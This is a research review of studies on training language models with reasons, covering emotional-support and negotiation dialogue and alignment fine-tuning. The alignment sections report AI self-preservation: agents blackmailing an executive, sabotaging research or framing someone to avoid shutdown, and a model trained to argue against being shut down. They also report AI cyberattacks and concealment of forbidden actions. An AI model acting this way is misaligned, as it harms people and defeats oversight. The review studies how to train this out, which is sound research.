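ESCoT is the only study in which reasoning lowers the overlap. The most likely explanation is its smaller training set, which had 1,195 examples, while the others had several thousand conversations or turns. A long chain of reasoning takes more examples to learn. When Ji and colleagues cut their training data to an eighth, BLEU-1 fell only slightly, from 24.66 to 23.28 (both after reinforcement learning), but at a sixteenth it fell to 3.32. Another possible explanation is how Zhang and colleagues chose their final model. They kept the version that did best on held-out data during training. If they measured that by total loss, they mostly selected for imitating the explanations, which make up four fifths of the text.

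The gains elsewhere are small. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect on ESConv, where two of their overlap measures rose with reasoning and two fell, and they warn that these measures don't reflect a model's true performance. Ji and colleagues report a larger gain of 2.1 points for their complete system, but its reinforcement learning rewarded the model for outputting the right emotion and strategy. A model without reasoning outputs neither, so it can't have had the same training.

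Agreement with the human supporter's strategy is a better test of choice than overlap, though it counts only the recorded decision as correct when others might have worked as well. The full CARE model picked the labelled strategy in 30.29% of turns, compared with 26.32% when the researchers removed all the reasoning. Fine-tuning on reasoning accounted for over half of the difference, reaching 28.64%, and reinforcement learning accounted for the rest. If the test set has as many turns per conversation as the training data, it contains about 2,700 turns, and the 2.3-point gain from fine-tuning is a little under two standard errors. The gain is also modest in practice, since the model still chooses a different strategy from the human supporter in about seven turns out of ten.

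Removing any one part of the chain lowered performance by at most 0.7 points, while removing all four lowered it by 4. Perhaps the model can infer each part from the others. Or it may benefit from writing any text before its reply, which only a control with irrelevant thoughts could rule out.

Three annotators with doctoral-level training in psychology preferred CARE's replies far more strongly than these numbers would suggest. Over 100 test cases, they chose CARE over the model trained on ESConv without reasoning 84% of the time, and they agreed fairly well (0.68). By contrast, in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, people who compared single lines barely distinguished the versions with and without thoughts.

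The example that Zhu and colleagues print is a reason for caution about that result. A seeker who has lost a job suspects that people are talking about them and feels like an outcast. The human supporter answers that someone would have mentioned a major problem, and advises them not to worry and to concentrate on finding work. Zhu and colleagues criticise this reply for playing down the seeker's concern. CARE's reply is almost identical, including the slip "one of them would have spoke up", yet they praise it for challenging a distorted belief, citing words that aren't in the printed reply. A model is very unlikely to compose that sentence from the conversation alone, so either the test conversation was also in the training data or the paper prints the wrong text. In either case, a metric based on overlap with the human reply would give CARE's printed reply a nearly perfect score, even though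 Zhu and colleagues considered the human reply poor.

Negotiation has one comparable ablation. For *PRISMA*, Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write conversations in which an employer bargains with a job candidate, or campers divide up food, water and firewood. They trained Llama 2 on an eight-part chain that starts with the other side's emotion, goes through a change of perspective, and ends with a strategy, a reason for it and the reply. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the reply fits the chosen strategy.

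| Parts before the reply | Job interviews | Camping supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy label | 0.648 | 0.722 |
| Strategy and the reason for it | 0.702 | 0.768 |
| Full chain | 0.823 | 0.861 |

The order is the same as in ESCoT, where replies also fitted their strategies better after longer reasoning. But Kajare and colleagues kept some part of the chain in every version, so their ablation doesn't show what the chain adds to training on replies alone. Raters scored bargaining from 1 to 5, and PRISMA beat the strongest rival system by about 0.2 points. Such a rating is a weaker test than the price a bot obtains, which He and colleagues measured in 2018. Kajare and colleagues call controlled user studies an important next step.

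### Whole conversations with a simulated seeker

Because a reply can look good to a rater without moving the conversation forward, the multiple-strategy study has its models hold complete conversations, with and without reasoning. GPT-5 plays the seeker, using the emotion, problem type and situation recorded for one of 130 test conversations in ESConv, and answers in one short sentence at a time. After each turn, GPT-5 also judges whether the seeker feels worse, feels the same, feels better or has solved the problem. The researchers convert these verdicts to numbers and average ten of them. A conversation succeeds if the average passes a threshold within ten turns.

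| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy per turn | 13.8% | – | – |
| Several strategies, written together | 17.7% | 32.3% | 34.6% |
| Several strategies, one at a time | 16.2% | 26.2% | 40.0% |

These are by far the largest effects in any of the ablations. Reasoning raised the number of successful conversations from 23 to 42 in one version and from 21 to 34 in the other. If the conversations are treated as independent, these gains are about 2.8 and 2.0 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain both together.

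The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the use of several strategies in one turn, which became more common with reasoning. But in the version that writes its strategies together, the average number of strategies per turn rose only from about 1.01 to 1.07, while the success rate nearly doubled. This suggests that most of the improvement came from something else, such as which strategy the model chose or how well it wrote the reply.

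GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all far stronger models than the 8-billion-parameter supporter, received instructions instead of fine-tuning, and none of them succeeded in a single conversation. This strange result raises doubts about the test itself. In one of DeepSeek-R1's failures, printed in the study, the simulated seeker is upset because two close friends have fallen out. DeepSeek-R1 helps to draft a message that sets boundaries, and the seeker thanks it, uses the message, and reports that both friends have agreed to talk to each other directly. The seeker says they feel relieved, then asks for tips on handling nerves before the call. From the seeker's fifth message onwards, the judge's score stays at the same positive value, apparently because the judge rates the seeker as better but the problem as unsolved. After ten turns the conversation counts as a failure.

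Success in this test seems to depend partly on whether the simulated seeker stops raising new concerns, and a model trained on ESConv may have learned from the dataset's crowd workers how to end a chat. If reasoning made the small model better at ending chats, the success rate would rise even if the seeker got no better support. The test also uses GPT-5 as both seeker and judge, so any GPT-5 bias towards one style of reply affects both the seeker's responses and the judge's ratings.

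Three professional annotators also ranked three systems on 50 sets of conversations, again with GPT-5 as the seeker. The model limited to one strategy, without reasoning, had the worst average rank (2.34, where 1 is best). The two complete systems, with several strategies, reasoning and reinforcement learning, ranked better, but in the opposite order to their success rates. The one that succeeded in 34.6% of conversations had an average rank of 1.66, and the one that succeeded in 40.0% had 2.00. The rankings therefore support the general direction of the result, but not the use of GPT-5's verdicts to measure finer differences. They also can't show the effect of reasoning alone, because the worst-ranked system also had only one strategy and no reinforcement learning.

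### Conversations with people

Two projects tested models in conversations with people. Chen and colleagues hired 30 workers, who talked with three models in 216 sessions of at least eight turns each. One model was trained on the conversations that GPT-4 wrote, one on ESConv, and one on ExTES, another set of synthetic conversations. On a scale from 0 to 3, the workers gave the first model 2.69 overall, the ESConv model 1.35 and the ExTES model 2.31.

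Chen and colleagues credit the reasoning chains for part of this success, but the model in the live sessions was trained on replies alone and wrote no chains itself. The reasoning could have helped only indirectly, by improving the replies GPT-4 wrote for the training data. Workers' ratings of samples of 30 conversations give this some support. On a scale from 0 to 3, conversations that GPT-4 wrote with full reasoning scored 2.86 for understanding the seeker and 2.79 for helpfulness, compared with 2.51 and 2.60 when GPT-4 only chose a strategy before each reply. Developers who generate training conversations may therefore benefit from including reasoning at that stage, even if they remove it before training. However, the live sessions mostly compare GPT-4's writing with that of crowd workers, and they did not include the version that reasons before replying.

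Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, used annotations in another way, without any fine-tuning. They took 504 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another, and had language models label each turn with three things: the listener's attitude to the proposal (unwilling, hesitant or willing), the beliefs behind that attitude, and the persuader's strategy. Trained volunteers then corrected the labels. The annotated turns from 404 of these conversations serve as a store of examples, which a model consults before it speaks:

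1. The model summarises the current exchange, and a search finds the five most similar annotated turns. The share of those turns with each attitude is averaged with the model's own probabilities, and the likeliest attitude wins.
2. The model reads similar annotated turns and writes down what the listener believes.
3. A new search finds ten turns with a similar summary and similar beliefs. Their strategies count for 70% of the final choice and the model's own preference for 30%.

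On the remaining 100 conversations, the retrieved examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50% to 73% for attitudes and from 21% to 40% for strategies. Without the examples, GPT-5 scored 72% and 23%. The strategy figures are less impressive given that the most common strategy, stating an opinion, accounts for 30% of all labels in the data. If the test conversations have the same mix, a program that always chose it would beat GPT-5 on strategies. So the retrieved examples help partly by showing how often these persuaders use each strategy.

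For the live test, six volunteers each chose five topics and let three systems try to persuade them. Five graduate students in linguistics then compared the systems turn by turn. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first system won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Reading the listener's state of mind | Empathy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with examples, against GPT-5 | 55 – 26 | 35 – 25 | 43 – 26 |
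| Qwen3-8B with examples, against GPT-5 told to reason first | 45 – 29 | 37 – 26 | 43 – 36 |
| GPT-5 told to reason first, against GPT-5 | 50 – 35 | 28 – 30 | 39 – 32 |

In conversations with real people on topics they chose, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, did better with annotated examples than the far larger GPT-5 did without them. This is encouraging, but the comparison changes both the model and the method. Qwen3-8B wasn't tested without the examples, so we don't know how much they contributed. GPT-5 also got only brief instructions, and telling it to reason closed much of the gap. None of the remaining differences was significant at the usual 5% level. The reported significance levels probably overstate the evidence, because turns from the same six people aren't independent.

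Only the third row compares the same model with and without reasoning in conversations with real people, and it involves no annotations. Reasoning helped GPT-5 most clearly in reading the listener, less in persuading, and not at all in showing empathy, which improved most in ESCoT. In every row, "persuasion" means how persuasive the students found a turn, though whether the volunteers changed their minds would have been a better measure.

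### More reasoning or more training

Adding reasoning to a data set also gives the model more text to train on. In ESCoT, every version made ten passes through the same conversations, but the full chain contains about 5.6 times as much text as the reply. The extra text covers the same subject and repeats details of the conversation, so training on it might improve a model's replies even if the model never used its reasoning to write them.

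In the multiple-strategy study, the imbalance is larger and easier to overlook. Four language models each wrote a chain of reasoning for nearly every turn, which produced 42,222 training examples with reasoning, compared with 10,679 without. Both models were trained for five passes over their own examples. Training therefore repeated each human reply about 20 times for the model with reasoning and 5 times for the plain model, and the examples with reasoning were also longer. The model with reasoning had a success rate of 32.3%, compared with 17.7% for the plain model. Training the plain model for 20 passes might have closed some of the gap, or the model might have started to memorise the replies and done worse.

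Another of the study's tests comes close to separating the two explanations. The researchers trained models on one annotator's chains at a time, which gives roughly as many examples as plain fine-tuning. They measured how often a model produced exactly the human supporter's sequence of strategies.

| Source of the reasoning | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% |
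| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% |
| All four | 29.7% |

Between half and four fifths of the gain remained with a single annotator, so repetition of the replies explains at most half of it. This is the best evidence in these studies that the reasoning itself improves the choice of strategy. However, the difference in length could still explain some of the gain, and the researchers didn't run the single-annotator models in the self-play test, where the effect was largest.

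CARE has the opposite imbalance. It fine-tuned on reasoning for only 8,186 of its 12,759 turns and still improved, but those were the turns on which DeepSeek-R1 had chosen the same strategy as the human supporter. Filtering out the less predictable turns could raise a model's strategy accuracy even without reasoning, so a fair control would train the plain model on the same 8,186 turns.

None of these studies compared versions of one fine-tuned model, with and without annotated reasoning, in live conversations with people, or measured whether real people felt better or got a better deal afterwards. If reasoning raised the share of people helped from 16% to 26%, as in the smaller of the two self-play effects, a trial would need about 265 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. That is more than the 72 that Chen and colleagues collected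 for each of their models, but not unreasonably many.

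## Whether behaviour trained with reasons carries over to new situations

Most of the emotional-support ablations tested a model on conversations like those in its training data. A model can do well on such a test by learning which replies are common in those conversations. Copied wording no longer fits in a situation unlike the training data, so doing well there is the strongest sign that a model has learned more than surface patterns.

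Reasons could help trained behaviour carry over to new situations because a set of examples usually fits several rules, as the question about 6 times 9 did. The rules "look for the pupil's mistake" and "always go back to the opening step" can produce the same replies in arithmetic, but only the first rule helps when a pupil writes a muddled paragraph. A thought attached to each reply could show a model which rule to carry over.

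The main evidence comes from alignment training, which developers use to make general assistants behave as intended.

### From giving advice to acting alone

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from across the AI industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent handling a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out.

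They trace the problem mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct apparently depended on the name.

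Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate dilemmas closely resembling those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three test dilemmas, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers next changed how they produced the transcripts. They added an instruction to Claude's prompt while it wrote its responses, then removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that admits uncertainty, acts openly, and objects to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. The responses now contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%.

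In a third kind of data, which looked much less like the test, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network, and asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a number. It asks why an automatic response once cut off thousands of customers, suggests that easily reversed measures could run without approval, and looks for ways to speed up human approval.

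| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. This is substantial transfer, because the model had trained on talking to people about their decisions, while the test required it to use tools and make decisions itself. But the advice was somewhat related to the test. To generate it, the researchers first gave a model a summary of the fault they wanted to correct, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asked which of Anthropic's principles applied. The conversations therefore differed from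 the test in form but covered related questions, such as when to respect human oversight.

In a broader automated audit, less closely tied to the three dilemmas, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on large sets of test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This comparison adds only a little evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

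### What differed besides the reasons

"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation that the user sees. Kutasov and colleagues switched off Claude's hidden thinking in all of these data sets, so the reasons are part of the reply y and there is no separate thought z. The experiments therefore test the value of training on replies that include reasons. Training on hidden thoughts attached to unchanged replies might work differently.

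The compared transcripts also differed in more than their reasoning, because the added instruction told the model what to value and how to act as well as leading it to reason. In a printed example written with the instruction, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data before an unfair comparison. It considers its obligations and decides to finish its urgent work, document the problem, object to the criteria and look for proper channels. In an example written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It also refuses, because sabotage would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks.

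Both transcripts therefore contain reasons. The first contains more, but it also demonstrates complaining openly as a better alternative to misbehaving. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the cause. To isolate the effect of the reasons, they would also have had to keep the conduct the same and change only the explanation.

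The last step in producing the advice raises the same difficulty. After the assistant had answered, another copy of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions gave 2%, which is within the margin of error. Advice about a dilemma is mostly explanation, so the answers presumably contained plenty of reasons before the rewrite. If so, explanations alone were not enough. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice or both, and it is impossible to tell from the 19% figure which improvement mattered.

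Transfer can also improve without added reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on chats in which users make harmful requests. They left the requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Behaviour in the three dilemmas then improved slightly faster. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a larger effect from changing the reward. Rewarding beneficial behaviour in 5% of the training data significantly improved results on 7 of 10 evaluations unlike that data, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations improved results on none.

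### A habit learned from arithmetic

A controlled test needs examples that are identical except for the reason. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) built one in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples). They used the trivial habit of putting the final answer in a box, as mathematicians do with a standard typesetting command.

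Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 150 arithmetic and algebra word problems, each with a worked solution and a boxed answer. They then asked it questions on seven other topics, including gift ideas, food and technical help, and counted how often it boxed its answers. In a second version of the training data, every solution began with a sentence saying that the writer always puts the final answer in a box. In other versions, the solutions began with unrelated sentences instead.

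| Sentence before each solution in training | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

From examples alone, the model learned to box answers to mathematics problems. With the stated rule, it boxed nearly everything.

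The third row helps to explain how, because training in that version ignored the boxed answer and so never directly taught the model to produce one. The model learned to write the sentence and then followed it, as it could already do before training. Starting the model's answer with the sentence at run time also made boxes more likely. But the rule doesn't have to come first. When de la Fuente and Conmy spread paraphrases of it evenly over the first five sentences, a newer model of the same size still boxed 95.6% of its answers.

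The neutral sentences are the most important control, because they don't mention boxes and still increased transfer. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. They suggest that the sentence about a set of problems may lead the model to treat any question as an exercise with a formatted answer. Alternatively, any fixed opening may become a cue. If a sentence always preceded a boxed answer in training, a model that starts with it elsewhere may also go on to box its answer. But a pure cue should work about equally well whatever its wording, and the rates range from 21.5% to 62.5%.

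An ablation that compares annotated replies with bare ones can therefore overstate how much the content of the annotations helps. In this experiment, the stated rule gained 84 points over bare replies, but the gain from its content, measured against the neutral sentences, was between 32 and 73 points. The ablations in counselling and negotiation had no such control.

The sentence about boxes also isn't a reason in the usual sense, because it states what the writer always does but not why, much like the thought of the tutor who turns every mistake into a question about the opening step. De la Fuente and Conmy describe it as a deliberately weak substitute for reasoning. Their result shows that stating a general rule helps a model apply it generally. That counted as success here because they wanted a box every time, but a tutor needs to know when a rule doesn't apply.

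### When the reason is part of the behaviour

De la Fuente and Conmy's other two tests used fuller reasons. In the first, they wanted a model to give weight to animal suffering where it was relevant. GPT-4.1 followed a short statement of principles to answer 500 everyday questions five times each. It then rewrote each answer to make the concern for animals more explicit. It also wrote a version that kept the recommendation but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones.

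One question is whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it. All three answers recommend moving it. The first two mention that spiders may be able to suffer, and the third points out that moving the spider avoids a mess.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested it on 200 new prompts, including kinds absent from the training data, such as role-play and creative writing. A judge model scored concern for animals from 0 to 5. Models trained on either version with moral reasons scored higher than both the untrained model and the model trained on practical reasons. They also answered questions about programming and science normally, without mentioning animals, so they had learned something more selective than the boxing habit.

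Because the recommendations match, this comparison avoids one weakness of *Teaching Claude Why*, but the scoring creates another. The judge scored responses on expressed concern, which two versions of the training data contained and the third left out. A model trained on practical reasons could recommend moving the spider every time and still get a low score. The result shows that a way of justifying advice carried over to new subjects. Testing whether the advice changed too would require scoring only the recommendation.

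For the second test, the researchers trained a model to argue for staying in operation when someone mentions shutting it down, an unwanted trait they wanted to study. Each answer again had three versions, but they were less closely matched this time. The last version removed the model's personal stake but still argued that a shutdown would lose useful history and interrupt work, so its reasons differed from the others' in kind and strength.

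Training used single questions and answers, while the test used 36 conversations of up to eight turns with another model, on subjects such as replacement and deactivation. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions, and the version with the most explicit personal reasons scored highest. In one conversation, the model works on a university help desk during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asks for a short note about an incident and says they don't want a pitch. The model still recommends keeping itself available throughout the move, because of what it has learned about the users' problems. Here the training changed how the model handled a request, as well as how it justified itself.

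The same design would suit tutoring. A researcher could take tutors' replies to arithmetic mistakes and make two copies of the data, leaving the replies unchanged in both. One copy would add thoughts that fit each reply, and the other would add neutral text of the same length. The researcher would train a model on each copy and test both on pupils' essays. The judge would see only the models' replies and score only the kind of teaching move each reply makes.

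### Identical examples, different principles

Reasons can also come before the examples, in separate texts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with model specs, documents that set out how a developer wants a model to behave. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on many varied synthetic documents discussing its spec.

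Li and colleagues' first experiment used preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Such preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining these preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

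The first copy preferred cheaper options in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data covered none of these topics, and copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly. Since the chats were identical, the documents must have determined how each copy generalised from them. This is the clearest evidence that reasons can determine which of several possible rules a model applies to new situations. However, the documents discussed the values themselves, so the model didn't have to infer them from the cheese chats.

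Li and colleagues then turned to dilemmas like those Anthropic had used, in which an email agent learns that the company may replace it and could leak data or endanger an employee. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example had one question and one answer, with or without written thoughts.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
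|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with thoughts | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Models that had first read about the spec did better than models fine-tuned on thoughts alone, even when their own fine-tuning examples had no thoughts. For these models, background reading was a better source of reasons than annotation of each turn. But the advantage shrank with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues tried up to 80,000 examples, and at the upper end Qwen3-32B came close to zero with thoughts alone. The main benefit of the documents is then that models need fewer fine-tuning examples, unless a harder test would still show a difference.

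Another comparison tested whether a spec needs explanations at all, using three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added detailed sub-rules of the same length as the explanations. Explanations and sub-rules both improved behaviour in the dilemmas, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. On Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with sub-rules. Explanations therefore seem particularly useful where a model might otherwise twist a rule, but more detailed rules can also help it deal with new cases.

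Kutasov and colleagues used documents in a similar way. Training on texts about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many describe ordinary difficult conversations, and a narrator explains how the AI reaches its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this narration matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

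### The cost of another model's reasoning

Training on reasons can also damage other abilities, depending on which model writes them. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the model being trained, rewrite the same initial answers about animals and shutdowns to give fuller reasons. They tested the trained models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

The untrained model got about 73% right. After training on its own rewrites, it got 67% with the animal-welfare data and 69% with the self-preservation data. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, it got between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score about as little as the model's own, so the loss seems to depend on how closely the text resembles what the model would write itself. But a general-knowledge test showed no clear difference between the two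 sources, and a mathematics test showed a similar loss with both.

GPT-4.1's reasons produced the stronger traits, so developers face a trade-off. This trade-off applies to much of the annotated dialogue data, because a strong model often writes the thoughts for a small one, as DeepSeek-R1 did for CARE.

De la Fuente and Conmy avoided most of the loss. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 thoughts and replies that Claude Opus had written to fit Li and colleagues' spec, and also on 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated general questions. They either mixed these answers in from the start or used them in a second round of training. The last column is the average rate of harmful actions in two shutdown dilemmas.

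| Training data | Science questions right | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's thoughts and replies | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own thoughts and replies, following the spec | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's, mixed with Qwen's general answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's, followed by Qwen's general answers | 71% | 41% |

Some of these figures come from separate test sessions, so only the large differences are meaningful. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to general questions restored nearly all of its science score and kept the new behaviour. With Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions, Qwen's science score was only 39%, so the benefit came from Qwen's own writing and not from the extra variety. Part of the original loss came from questions on which the trained model never reached a final answer, but it also did worse than the untrained model on those it finished.

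### Whether the behaviour lasts

In the last row of that table, harmful actions returned to the untrained level after further training on harmless general answers that didn't mention shutdowns or ethics. Developers often train a model in several stages, so a behaviour that transfers widely at one stage may be gone by the time anyone uses the model.

De la Fuente and Conmy tested this directly on two models that Li and colleagues had released. One had been fine-tuned only on thoughts and replies, while the other had first been trained on the documents about the spec. They then trained both models on harmless general examples. At their worst points, the first model had lost 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. The documents seem to have made the behaviour more durable, although this is a single training run, and the second model had also received more training on the spec.

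Anthropic's results look better. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution and others without them, then put all the versions through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas the training that erased behaviour in Qwen was not aimed at harmlessness.

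For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the wrong one. Both sets included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three copies in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

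On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. This may be because training on any text about AI misconduct makes the subject more prominent for a model. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

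Two differences help reconcile this result with Li and colleagues'. First, OpenAI did not fine-tune its model on examples of good conduct after training it on the documents, and in Li and colleagues' experiments neither documents nor examples alone came close to the effect of both together. Second, OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in particular situations, whereas a spec sets out principles for the model itself. Still, training on descriptions of good decisions and the reasons for them clearly isn't sufficient.

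### How far the effects reach

Some new situations are further from the training data than others, and how different they look may be a poor guide to that distance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures it using the model's internal activity. The paper studies models that behave badly in many settings after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity for each test prompt and compared it with the average for the training prompts. In all twelve settings they tried, the further a prompt was from that average, the less the fine-tuning affected the model's response to it.

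Training with reasons may not follow the same pattern, but the measure could help interpret Anthropic's results. A conversation about a power grid looks very different from a blackmail plot, but the model's internal representations of the two may be fairly close, since each involves a conflict between reaching a goal and respecting human control. If so, the advice worked because the test was closer to the training data than it looked, and its effect should weaken in situations that don't involve such a conflict.

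More recent experience at Anthropic supports some caution. By May 2026 the company had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original dilemmas. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) nevertheless lists serious misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that studying what happens inside models is increasingly necessary to find the causes of misconduct and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

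These incidents didn't test the effect of training with reasons, so they don't contradict the measured drop from 22% to 1%, but they do affect how much that drop matters. Kutasov and colleagues had warned in May that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. With training on reasons, good behaviour carried over from giving advice to a few shutdown dilemmas, but this training has not made Claude behave well everywhere.

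## Whether the content of the reasoning matters

De la Fuente and Conmy's model boxed more of its answers even when the added sentences had nothing to do with boxes. A dialogue model trained on thoughts might also improve for reasons unrelated to what the thoughts say. There are three main explanations for an improvement:

- Content: the thought contains something true about the situation or the best move, and the model uses it in the reply.
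- Extra text: a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so any text before the reply gives it more computation with which to work out what to say.
- Format: a block of reasoning signals what type of response comes next, whatever the block contains.

Most dialogue ablations only remove the thoughts, and all three explanations predict that this will make a model worse. Chen and colleagues, for instance, found that removing a middle reasoning step hurt performance most, and concluded that the model needs a complete logical sequence. But removing a step also shortens the reasoning, which may have contributed to the drop.

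Better controls keep the conversations and replies the same and change only the thought. Suppose a pupil wrote 99 for 6 times 9, and the tutor, thinking that a question would help find the slip, asks what 6 times 9 is. A filler control replaces that thought with meaningless text of the same length, such as a row of dots. A swapped control uses a thought from another example, perhaps about a pupil who can't simplify a fraction. A wrong-strategy control keeps the facts about this pupil but names a different move, such as giving the answer, although the reply still asks for 6 times 9. The table gives the predicted performance of each control compared with training on the real thoughts.

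| Thought in training | If content matters | If extra text matters | If format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Filler | Worse | Same | Worse, unless the filler also works as a signal |
| Another example's | Worse | Same | Same |
| Wrong strategy | Worse | Same | Same |

If only the content of the thoughts matters, training on swapped thoughts should work about as well as training without thoughts. A swapped thought is unrelated to the reply, so a model that learned perfectly would ignore it. A real model might do worse because it might follow the irrelevant thought.

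Some swapped thoughts in these controls will name the right strategy by chance. Given how often each label occurs in ESConv, two supporter turns picked at random share a strategy about 15% of the time. The wrong strategies also have to vary at random. If there were only two strategies and the thought always named the wrong one, the model could learn to choose the strategy the thought didn't name, and the thought would be as informative as a true one.

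### Thoughts from the wrong maze

The best-known evidence that the content of reasoning can matter little comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a record of a search, called a trace, and then the path through the maze. The searches used A*, a standard algorithm that keeps exploring whichever cell seems to lie on the shortest route to the goal.

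Three models with 380 million parameters were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, always with correct paths. One was trained on the paths alone, one on the paths with the correct traces, and one on the paths with traces swapped between mazes. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved. Wilson's algorithm generated the training mazes, and the other columns show results on mazes from different generators.

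| Traces in training | Wilson's | Kruskal's | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

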